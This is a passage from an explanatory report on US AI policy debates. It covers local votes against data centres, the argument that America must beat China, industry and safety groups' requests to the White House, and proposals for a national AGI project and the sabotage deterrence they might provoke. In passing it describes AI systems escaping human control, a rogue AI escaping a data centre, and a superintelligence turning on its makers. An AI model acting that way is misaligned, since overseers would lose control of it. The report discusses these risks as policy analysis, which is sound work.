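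Safety groups have reasons to hesitate over such campaigns. A national moratorium would slow American laboratories, but unless other countries set similar limits, some of the data centres would move abroad, as Anthropic and IFP warned. Local bans are even easier to avoid, because a developer that loses in one county can try the next. Joining a campaign about water and noise would also tie a safety group to demands that a developer could meet, for instance with better cooling, without making its AI safer.

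### The votes of November 2026

Local opposition still grew quickly. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. In *Data Centers on the Ballot*, Montminy (2026) calls this the largest wave of such votes on record and adds that six earlier measures that year had all gone against the industry too.

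Citizens' petitions put most of these measures on the ballot, 31 of the 38 in a September count. About half of the 50 measures planned for 2026 were bans or temporary halts, and others were advisory questions, votes on a particular project or changes to zoning rules. Many of the bans apply to data centres of 25 megawatts or more, one-eightieth the capacity of the training site that Anthropic planned for 2027.

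Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury voted to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, and five other towns approved outright bans (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In an October poll, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat there after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers".

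The voters complained about electricity, water, noise and land use. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions local control. Neither list includes human extinction. A Piqua resident who votes for a ban to keep their electricity bill down is backing a policy that Yudkowsky might like, but for an unrelated reason.

The companies responded mainly by addressing electricity prices. Anthropic promised in *Covering electricity price increases* to pay for any rise in consumers' bills that its data centres caused, and the new permitting law takes a similar approach to transmission costs. But *Build AI in America* had recommended federal land because developers there can avoid local zoning, and a town's ban would presumably not apply on a military base. The organisers in Ohio are trying to put a statewide limit of 25 megawatts into the state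 constitution. They failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed to do so in 2026, and are aiming for November 2027.

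## The argument that the United States must beat China

Supporters of chip controls and supporters of faster permits often give the same reason, that the United States must develop powerful AI before China does. Put that briefly, it sounds like a single claim, but it contains at least four:

1. Powerful AI will decide the balance of power between countries.
2. It is coming soon, within years rather than decades.
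3. China will build it if America does not.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of haste.

The usual conclusion is that America should build AI as fast as it can. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which compares two dangers. Suppose that haste lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by *a* and raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by *b*. If *L* is how bad the Chinese lead would be and *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be, haste is worthwhile only when

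*a × L > b × C*

If, for example, developing AI faster made a Chinese lead 10 percentage points less likely and human extinction 1 point more likely, it would be worthwhile only if a Chinese lead were more than a tenth as bad as extinction. People who think faster development adds no extinction risk don't need to make this comparison, while those who think it adds a lot will look for other ways to stay ahead, such as keeping chips from China, which slows China without speeding up American development.

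| | Accelerationists | Safety advocates who want America to lead | Safety advocates who oppose the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will decide the balance of power | Yes | Yes | Only if somebody can control it |
| It is coming soon | Mostly yes, though their case does not need AGI | Yes | Many agree |
| China will build it if America does not | Yes | Yes, but chip controls can delay it | Not if a treaty stops both countries |
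| A Chinese lead is worse than the risks of haste | Yes, because they think the risks are small | A Chinese lead is very bad, but so is carelessness | No |
| Conclusion | Build quickly, with few rules | Stay ahead, restrict chips, test and guard the models | Stop racing and negotiate |

### Andreessen's version

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) treats most fears about AI as moral panic but makes an exception for China. He says the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China, rather than the West, wins global dominance in it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). His reason is that the Chinese government sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that system of control around the world. He wants the West to pursue AI with "maximum force and speed".

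He could reach this conclusion easily because he had already dismissed the fear of killer AI. If *b* is zero, even a small reduction in the chance of a Chinese lead justifies haste.

The threat he describes also does not depend on AGI. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in July 2023 that Chinese companies already led the world in AI security cameras, and that they could offer a foreign president better control over the population. A safety advocate who talks about the race is usually thinking of a system that could outthink its makers, so the two can agree that "America must win" while meaning different things by the race.

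In the same interview, Andreessen said that he could have two conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). He said that officials disliked the technology companies and wanted to damage them, but wanted American companies to succeed once he brought up China. Andreessen hoped that this would get people to think beyond their own borders. He may well have been sincere, but anyone who wants something from Congress could use the same observation, including people who want more regulation.

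Partners at his firm, a16z, kept making the argument as Chinese models improved. In April 2025 Anjney Midha said of the race, "We must win." According to Semafor's *The US ‘must win’ the AI race with China* (2025), he thought DeepSeek's success should lead American companies to speed up rather than slow down out of caution. Two months later, according to Awesome Capital's *Andreessen 'Cold War' Warn* (2025), Andreessen compared the "two-horse race" with China to the Cold War and predicted that AI would become the "control layer" for much else. By August, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, were attributing the shift in policy from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" partly to China's rapid progress.

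The firm's support for open models is hard to reconcile with this argument. Horowitz (2026), in *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America’s Future*, complains that the Biden administration treated AI like the secret Manhattan Project while Chinese developers took the lead in open models. He argues that because models carry values, Chinese ones will shape how devices around the world describe events such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. That is a reason for America to publish good models, but anyone can download them, including the Chinese army. Horowitz answers that secrecy was always a delusion because American laboratories employ so many Chinese nationals. If he is right, America cannot keep a lead in models for long, and the race is about whose models the rest of the world uses.

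### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei made the best-known safety version of this argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it so that more countries had a reason to join. The aim was to isolate the worst adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", a passage quoted in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

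Amodei accepts all four premises in some form, but the fourth is much harder for him than for Andreessen, because he thinks AI could wipe out humanity. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The Cairo Review treats his later position as a reversal. He may instead have come to think that a race is unavoidable, in which case he could still fear races but prefer that the more careful side win. That reasoning requires the American side to be more careful, yet in the essay Amodei also wants it to build quickly.

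The coalition also requires trust in the governments that lead it. A critic in Current Affairs objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and is helping to arm an American military whose commander-in-chief the critic considers dangerous. This is another objection to the fourth premise, because an American lead could also turn out badly.

In his later essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei himself calls it "deeply unclear" whether existing political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

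### Safety as defence policy

Other safety advocates use the race with China to argue for policies they would want anyway. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) made this argument in a letter to the White House, which proposed that the intelligence agencies help protect the leading laboratories from foreign spies. The agencies would also attack the laboratories' systems in realistic tests so that the companies could fix the weaknesses. Any laboratory that leased federal land would have to take part. Others could decline, but they would lose access to sensitive government contracts.

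Anthropic (2025) also argued for security, telling the White House that the theft of even one frontier model could significantly harm the whole system of export controls. China cannot buy the best chips, but a spy who steals a finished model gets the product of those chips without training anything.

Better security serves both AI safety and competition with China unusually well. A data centre that keeps spies out is also harder for a rogue AI system to escape from, so a safety advocate can argue for better security on military grounds without giving up much. The two goals overlap less on testing. A government that worries about China will want to know whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon, and whether a Chinese model contains a hidden back door. It may be less interested in whether an American model obeys its developers.

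### What they asked the White House for in March 2025

On 6 February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public, including all these groups, what should go into its AI Action Plan. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* the request, the plan would set out the actions needed "to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Anyone who replied therefore had a strong reason to write about dominance. The fact that nearly everyone did is poor evidence of what they believed, and what they asked for is more informative.

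In OpenAI's reply, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. He used the race to support almost every request, including one about copyright. If Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American companies could not rely on fair use, he argued, "the race for AI is effectively over". (Fair use is the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.)

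Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, argued that burdensome rules on model development would hurt start-ups, which often have no lawyers, and so help China. They wanted the government to punish people who use AI to break the law instead of regulating how models are built.

The most surprising reply came from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter. Jason Van Beek, who wrote the reply, had spent twenty years advising John Thune, by then the Republican leader in the Senate, and he knew how to write for Republicans. The institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) mentions "maintaining global dominance" and calls for a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control, under a heading about keeping the presidency from losing power to them.

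| | Chips | Energy | Testing | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues for a16z | Export rules do not appear in their summary; they want public computing power for start-ups and researchers | Does not appear in their summary | No burdensome duties on developers; a new institute would offer evaluation tools | Enforce existing laws against people who cause harm with AI |
| Lehane for OpenAI | Keep strict limits on China; keep the Diffusion Rule's tiers, but put more countries in the top one and end the caps | Faster permits, exclusions from environmental review, loans and tax credits | Voluntary, through one federal office | Protection for companies that take part, including from state laws on frontier models |
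| Anthropic | Ban H20 sales to China; allow fewer chips without a licence; fund enforcement | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027, with faster permits | Keep the AI Safety Institute; require tests if evidence shows critical national-security risks | Not among the main areas of its request |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Keep and strengthen the Diffusion Rule; extend controls to cloud access | Faster permits for data centres, power plants, lines and factories | Strengthen the AI Safety Institute; make safeguards against weapons of mass destruction a condition of federal contracts | No request concerning AI developers |
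| Future of Life Institute | Chips that report their location and shut down unless the government keeps renewing their licence | Privileged access to the grid only for companies with verified security | Compulsory off-switches, regularly tested | Penalties for developing AI with superhuman powers of persuasion |

Support for faster permits extended beyond Anthropic and its plan for data centres. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group that does not build AI and so lacks a laboratory's business interest, agreed with the accelerationists on permits. It asked for permitting reform across the whole industry and wrote of "responsibly accelerating" construction. The Future of Life Institute wanted something closer to Biden's bargain, in which companies would have to show that their systems were secure before they got special access to electricity.

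OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on chip exports to China but not on exports to nearly all other countries. Buyers in middle-tier countries could then order up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, and Anthropic wanted to lower that limit because smugglers might use such orders. It also wanted to require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. OpenAI wanted to move most middle-tier countries into the top tier, partly so that they would build on American technology rather than Huawei's.

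The Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) gives an openly accelerationist view of exports, a subject a16z's summary does not cover. The Alliance, an advocacy group, wanted controls aimed narrowly at adversaries, and warned that friendly countries would turn to China if America refused to supply them. It also recalled that Japan largely shut out Western technology in 1603 and could not resist when an American fleet arrived in 1853. Japan's experience shows the danger of falling 250 years behind, but it has less bearing on whether a company should test a model before releasing it.

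The clearest disagreement was about what companies should owe the public in return for the freedom to build. OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation and wanted protection from state legislation such as SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, on the safety of the largest models. The Alliance for the Future also wanted to stop states from creating their own liability or licensing rules for AI. Anthropic would accept compulsory testing, but only after the government had gathered evidence that it was needed. It said its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become worryingly better at helping with parts of biological weapons development.

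The camps disagreed even more sharply about open models, though both based their arguments on competition with China. Ramaswamy and colleagues called government support for open models vital, and the Alliance wanted public money for them. Van Beek called the release of the most dangerous models a "free giveaway" to adversaries and wanted export controls on them, with no open-source exception.

The two safety groups asked for little on liability, although safety advocates often want strict liability rules. They may have left out requests that they expected a Republican administration to reject. If so, the letters understate how much the groups disagreed with the accelerationists.

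### The AI Safety Institute's new name

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would remain AI companies' main contact for voluntary testing and concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department also told it to assess foreign AI systems, including checking for back doors, and to guard against what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

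Much of this resembled the requests from March. OpenAI had suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single point of contact with the federal government, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Lehane suggested offering companies protection from liability if they let the institute review their models. Anthropic had asked the government to preserve the institute and give it more national-security work. Americans for Responsible Innovation had wanted it to evaluate foreign models such as DeepSeek's R1. It is hard to tell whether any of these letters influenced the department, which may just have wanted "safety" out of the name.

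For safety advocates, the result was better than abolition. In July Anthropic encouraged the government to keep investing in the centre, with a focus on "the most unique and acute national security risks". But the defence argument justified testing models because they might help America's enemies, which gave the centre a weaker mandate to investigate models that might escape everyone's control.

### How much safety rules would cost America

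People who accept all four premises still have grounds to object to safety rules only if the rules would meaningfully reduce America's lead. In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander estimated how large the reduction would be.

He assumes that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. He then looks at two measures that safety advocates supported, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both mostly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities, report dangerous findings and protect whistleblowers.

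METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He supposes that OpenAI might have to spend $25 million to do the same work. If training GPT-6 cost $25 billion or more, the tests would add about 0.1 per cent to that cost. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 per cent. He adds perhaps another 1 per cent for the next round of requests, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

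*10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8*

So America's computing power would fall from ten times China's to about 9.8 times. If each factor of ten is worth a lead of one to two years, America would lose between three and six days of its lead.

The estimate is useful because it shows what an opponent would have to dispute. Alexander considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that there will be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10 per cent would multiply the cost by about 2.6. By the same conversion, the loss would be five to ten months, which would matter in a close race.

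Some of his assumptions are also weaker than others. The cost of testing does not fall much when a model is cheaper to train, so the same $25 million would be 2.5 per cent of a $1 billion training run, not counting delay. Delay is hard to convert into money. A rule that made a company wait three months before releasing each model might add little to its spending on chips but still use up an eighth to a quarter of a lead of one to two years.

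The estimate also leaves out the largest requests, which are for a pause in AI development. Alexander says that most people who want a pause want one that binds China too, so neither country would fall behind. The Future of Life Institute's proposed moratorium did not depend on China's participation. Its supporters can't rely on the figure of 1 or 2 per cent, and would have to argue that it is not worth being the first to build an uncontrollable system.

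Alexander's argument is stronger when he compares safety rules with chip sales. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress in which America adds about 30 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there is no smuggling, but only about 1.7 times as much if Washington allows the direct chip sales to China then under discussion. In another projection, aggressive exports put China ahead. David Sacks nevertheless opposed safety rules and supported chip sales. Sacks argues that the sales would help America, but anyone who fears losing the race should worry far more about them than about a published safety policy.

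Some safety measures might help America win. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and location tags on chips would make smuggling harder. Alexander writes of himself and other safety advocates that "we actually want to win the race with China", because people who take superintelligence seriously don't want dictators to have it. This part of the safety camp shares the accelerationists' goal of winning as well as their language, but disagrees with them about how dangerous superintelligence is.

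### Safety advocates who reject the race

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, rejects this argument. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he attacks Amodei's coalition and says that some of its supporters privately call the strategy "crush China". He thinks the strategy harms American security, whatever one's ethics or politics, mainly because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that the first country to build an uncontrollable system would gain no power over its rivals, because the system would hold the power. He wants governments to set safety standards for their own companies and encourage AI tools that people can control.

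This objection to the first premise holds only if control is as hard as he thinks. If engineers could solve the problem with an extra year of work, a country with a year's lead would have time to solve it, and Amodei's plan would make some sense. But if the problem will take decades, no plausible lead is long enough. Tegmark has since described the safety community as increasingly split, with one side believing that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own company or country should build it first.

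He calls the race a delusion, but the institute he leads told Donald Trump, in its letter to the White House, that it wanted to keep America dominant. This is a good reason not to read too much into race language. A month later, in *The White House AI Action Plan*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2025), accused companies including Anthropic, DeepMind and Microsoft of exaggerating in their lobbying, for instance by presenting regulation as surrender to China.

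Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has long studied the effects of such language. In a 2018 paper with the philosopher Stephen Cave, he distinguished the danger of an actual race from the danger of talking about one. Talk alone can persuade each side that the other will cut corners, so both do, and it can make cooperation on safety look naive or disloyal. He returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

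The Cairo Review applies a similar argument to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a decisive advantage. If Chinese leaders share that belief, they have a reason to sabotage American data centres or move against Taiwan when they think American companies are getting close. They might act by mistake, since outsiders cannot easily tell how close a secretive laboratory is to AGI. The essay also traces chip controls partly to AI safety researchers, who proposed limits on computing power to prevent misuse by anyone before policymakers directed the idea at China.

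The third premise is weaker than Washington usually assumes. Alexander, who accepts the race for the sake of argument, thinks that Chinese leaders, with a few exceptions such as DeepSeek's chief executive, do not really believe in superintelligence. He thinks they plan to follow American models a year or two behind and win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. If he is right, American laboratories set the pace for both countries, and slowing them would also slow China somewhat, at least until it had enough chips of its own. But the plan could change, and China may later build superintelligence by copying, even if its leaders do not believe in it today.

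In a passage that Alexander quotes, the campaign group PauseAI says that it is "primarily asking for an international pause", through a strongly enforced treaty that China would have to sign. It expects China to agree if the treaty reliably stops everyone else. The group therefore accepts that America should not stop alone, and rejects only the assumption that China cannot be persuaded to stop too. The Alliance for the Future instead advised the White House to sign no AI treaties and to withdraw from any agreement that conflicts with American policy.

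## Proposals for a government project to build AGI

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress proposed a government programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China does. A former OpenAI safety researcher had predicted a similar project a few months earlier. The idea dismayed many safety advocates, and libertarian accelerationists had different reasons to object.

### The Commission's recommendation

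The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* contained 32 recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve it. In the first recommendation, the Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would provide the money. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the rules that let the government move defence orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Anthropic estimated that electrical transformers took about three years to arrive. With this rating, a manufacturer would have to fill the AGI project's orders before those of its ordinary customers.

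The Commission did not specify who would own the finished system or how anyone would keep it under control. Its definition of AGI was also inconsistent. The technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans at all cognitive work, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched humans would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so it is unclear what the project would have had to build.

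Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues. He expected the government to hire companies to do the work, as he said it had for the atomic bomb and the moon landings. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. He promoted the idea in the press, telling Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* reports that he also suggested simpler regulation of data centres.

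Critics looked in the Commission's report for evidence that China was racing to build AGI and found almost none. The 793-page report mentions AGI only where it recommends building it. The Commission itself found that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. China's best-known AI plan, from 2017, aims for world leadership by 2030, but its targets are for building a large industry rather than AGI. The critics also found mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. They compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, although it had four and the United States had dozens.

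None of this proves that China was not racing to build AGI. A secret programme would leave few traces in public documents, and a mistake about ChatGPT's version number does not make a claim about AGI false. But the Commission wanted an effort on a wartime scale, which called for better evidence than a commissioner's assurance. Kuiken argued that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, but no evidence could refute that assumption.

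Axios also asked him about the danger of humans losing control of AGI. He granted that there were risks, but said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That is a good answer to the question of who should own AGI, but it doesn't address whether anyone could control it.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. He had been an early member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, before the company dismissed him that spring. People in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), but his essays brought the idea to a much wider audience. The Commission made its recommendation five months later. The timing suggests that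 he influenced it, though Kuiken did not mention him to Axios.

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects it to act as it did in early 2020, when officials played down Covid and then, within weeks, shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began more than two years after Albert Einstein wrote to the president about the bomb. Aschenbrenner thinks the trigger for an AGI project could be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system that helps a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI labs.

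He expects an arrangement more like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing than an army takeover of the laboratories. It might be a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the laboratories, which would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The government would keep the military uses. Once the danger had passed, the companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to make the 707 airliner.

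He thinks companies cannot do this alone, mainly because of the risk of theft. He doubts that any private firm can keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence, and a laboratory's caution achieves little if a careless foreign government steals its work. He also fears that a chief executive with a superintelligence could overthrow the government.

His safety argument is about the rivalry among American laboratories, which a lead over China does not reduce. If the laboratories merged under one chain of command, its leaders could decide to "spend some of our lead" on a three-month delay to check a worrying test result.

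Aschenbrenner calls his main claim, that there will be a government project to build AGI, a prediction and not a recommendation. But he also calls the project "the only sane" option, so he is recommending it too. He admits that the government might turn out to be incompetent.

The essays could appeal to both camps. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post reviewing Aschenbrenner's record, notes that he wrote alternately as a libertarian, a hawk and an alignment researcher. Accelerationists could welcome the prospect of a trillion-dollar data centre and a decade of progress in a year. He also took loss of control seriously and wanted someone to have the power to order a delay, which could appeal to safety advocates. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) traced his roots to effective altruism, and Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, shared his work online.

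Readers in each camp also had to overlook a lot that they disagreed with. Aschenbrenner wanted to end the open release of the most advanced models, which many accelerationists consider essential, and he rejected the idea that private companies should command the equivalent of nuclear arsenals. He also expected the project to go straight through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and to have superintelligence by 2030. Someone who thinks this would probably kill everyone is unlikely to be much reassured by government control.

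### What the project would be for

People used the popular phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" for plans with very different aims. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-friendly think tank on the right, proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety in *Politico* in 2023. He wanted the leading laboratories to share their plans confidentially with the government and collaborate on safety research. The government would build data centres with no connection to outside networks, where companies would have to train and test their riskiest models. Hammond's plan was meant to ease competition among companies, whereas the Commission wanted to win a race between countries.

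*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) recommends an equivalent of Apollo, the civilian programme that put people on the moon. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND think tank, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 per cent of American economic output a year, which would be roughly $100 billion today. But the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to make one weapon, whereas Chessen and Martell think AGI will be useful in so many fields that the country which applies it best will gain the most.

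Their programme would pay for education, energy, shared data, safety research and alternatives to the kinds of AI that companies already favour. It would also set up advice services for small businesses, like those the government has long provided for farmers. They want the programme to be public because they think people will reject a technology they do not trust. They cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count, it caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with bombs and radiation frightened the public and slowed its spread.

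Chessen and Martell also hope that a peaceful, scientific programme would be less likely to provoke China. That may be optimistic, since Apollo was part of a race with the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner wanted someone to have the power to slow all the laboratories down, but their plan would not give anyone that power, because it would leave the laboratories competing with one another.

Some safety advocates would go much further and put AGI under international control. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Its member countries would jointly run one secure institution to develop advanced AI, and would ban all other advanced AI development so that it had no competitors. Companies could still make narrower AI products. The proposal did not explain how to persuade governments to agree to the ban, which is probably the hardest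 part.

| | Purpose | Who would own the models | Who would be shut out | How safety would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission | Get AGI before China | Not specified; companies would work under contract | China | Not specified |
| Aschenbrenner | Get superintelligence first and survive the consequences | A joint venture under government direction | Authoritarian rivals; other countries could share the benefits if they gave up their own projects | One chain of command could delay training |
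| Hammond | Make AI safe | Presumably the companies | Nobody in particular | Joint research; secure government sites for risky models |
| Chessen and Martell | Spread the benefits of AI through American society | Presumably the companies | Nobody in particular | Government-funded research and testing |
| MAGIC | Prevent an uncontrolled race | The member countries together | Every other developer of advanced AI | A ban on rival projects |

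Aschenbrenner would also bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies as partners, much as Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. He would offer other countries, including some that are not democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves. The result would be close to a monopoly led by America, whereas MAGIC's supporters want a monopoly so that no country has to fear one held by another.

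### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is one of the best-known attacks on the Commission's idea. It argues that China would not let an American project finish. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

The Chinese government would see both likely outcomes of an American project to build superintelligence as terrible. The Americans could lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, which would put China at their mercy. China would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before either happened. Spies could bribe or blackmail staff, and hackers could covertly tamper with a training run so that the model performed poorly. If that failed, China could attack a data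 centre's cooling or power supply and, in the worst case, fire missiles at the data centre.

Moving the computers underground would not help much. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise the project. The project would also have to decide what to do about its staff, because a large share of the top researchers are Chinese citizens.

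"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that the great powers are already in a stalemate, because any country that made a serious bid for sole control of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends that governments make the stalemate safer by stating clearly which actions they would respond to and how, and by putting large data centres far from cities.

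The argument is persuasive about motives but weaker on timing, because China could easily misjudge how close an American project was to success. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several critics of MAIM. One is David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, who set out what would have to change before it could work as a deterrent. The paper also warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

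Private laboratories also face the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. A government project would increase the threat mainly by announcing that America was seeking dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues also reject the alternatives at both extremes. They think a hands-off policy, with open models and unrestricted chip sales, would arm terrorists and rivals, and that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid. Hendrycks, the head of a leading safety group, was therefore arguing against the pause campaigners as well as those who wanted to race. He and his co-authors mention an international consortium only briefly, and say it has interested policymakers less than a national project has.

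### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to superintelligence without disputing the premises of the case for one. It supposes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. On those assumptions, it argues, a race would be extremely dangerous even for the country that was ahead.

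A decisive advantage would have to include a way to overcome China's nuclear weapons. China would then see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was complete. The United States could avoid this danger if China had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then China would not be racing. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but Manhattan Project secrets leaked to the Soviet Union, and a huge data centre is harder to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

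Better security does not solve the problem. America gains little by building the model first if Chinese spies can steal it, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to use force.

If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, loss of control would also be more likely and more serious. A decisive lead probably requires very fast improvement, because other countries would otherwise have time to catch up or intervene, and fast improvement leaves little time to test each new system. A system that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably also defeat the American ones if it stopped obeying its makers.

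A hawk could accept all this and still want to race, believing that China will race anyway. Katzke and Futerman consider a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If that government thinks a Chinese victory would be no better than extinction, it will build the superintelligence.

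Their answer is that both countries would prefer a world in which neither builds. They describe the situation with a game, in which higher numbers are better and America's result comes first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The paper prints the 0 and the 2 the other way round. Read in the usual order, that would make holding back the best choice whatever China did, which contradicts the authors' description of the game.)

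If China holds back, America does best by holding back too. If China races, America does best by racing. So the right choice depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to America, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when

*10p > 1 + p, that is, when p > 1/9*

With these numbers, America should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that China will do the same. The numbers are only illustrative, and the important one is the 2 for racing alone. Somebody like Aschenbrenner, who thinks America could win the race and keep control, might put it well above 10. Racing would then be the better choice whatever China did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had held back.

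Katzke and Futerman want governments to build trust through inspections. They think these would work because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. This is doubtful, because companies train their most powerful models to sell them, and an inspector at a data centre might see only another commercial training run.

Their argument is also weaker against people who do not expect AGI to give a decisive advantage. Chessen and Martell, for instance, call the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided but still support a national programme.

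### Who would control the controllers

Katzke and Futerman also warn that a successful American project could end American democracy. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China, which would make a coup much easier. A race would increase the risk, because officials would have to work quickly and in secret.

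Aschenbrenner uses the fear of a coup to argue for the project. He thinks courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for more than two centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories collapsed when first tested. But the Manhattan Project is an awkward model for accountable government, since Congress and even the vice president did not know about it. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, but this would help only if they still needed the Senate's consent once they had a superintelligence.

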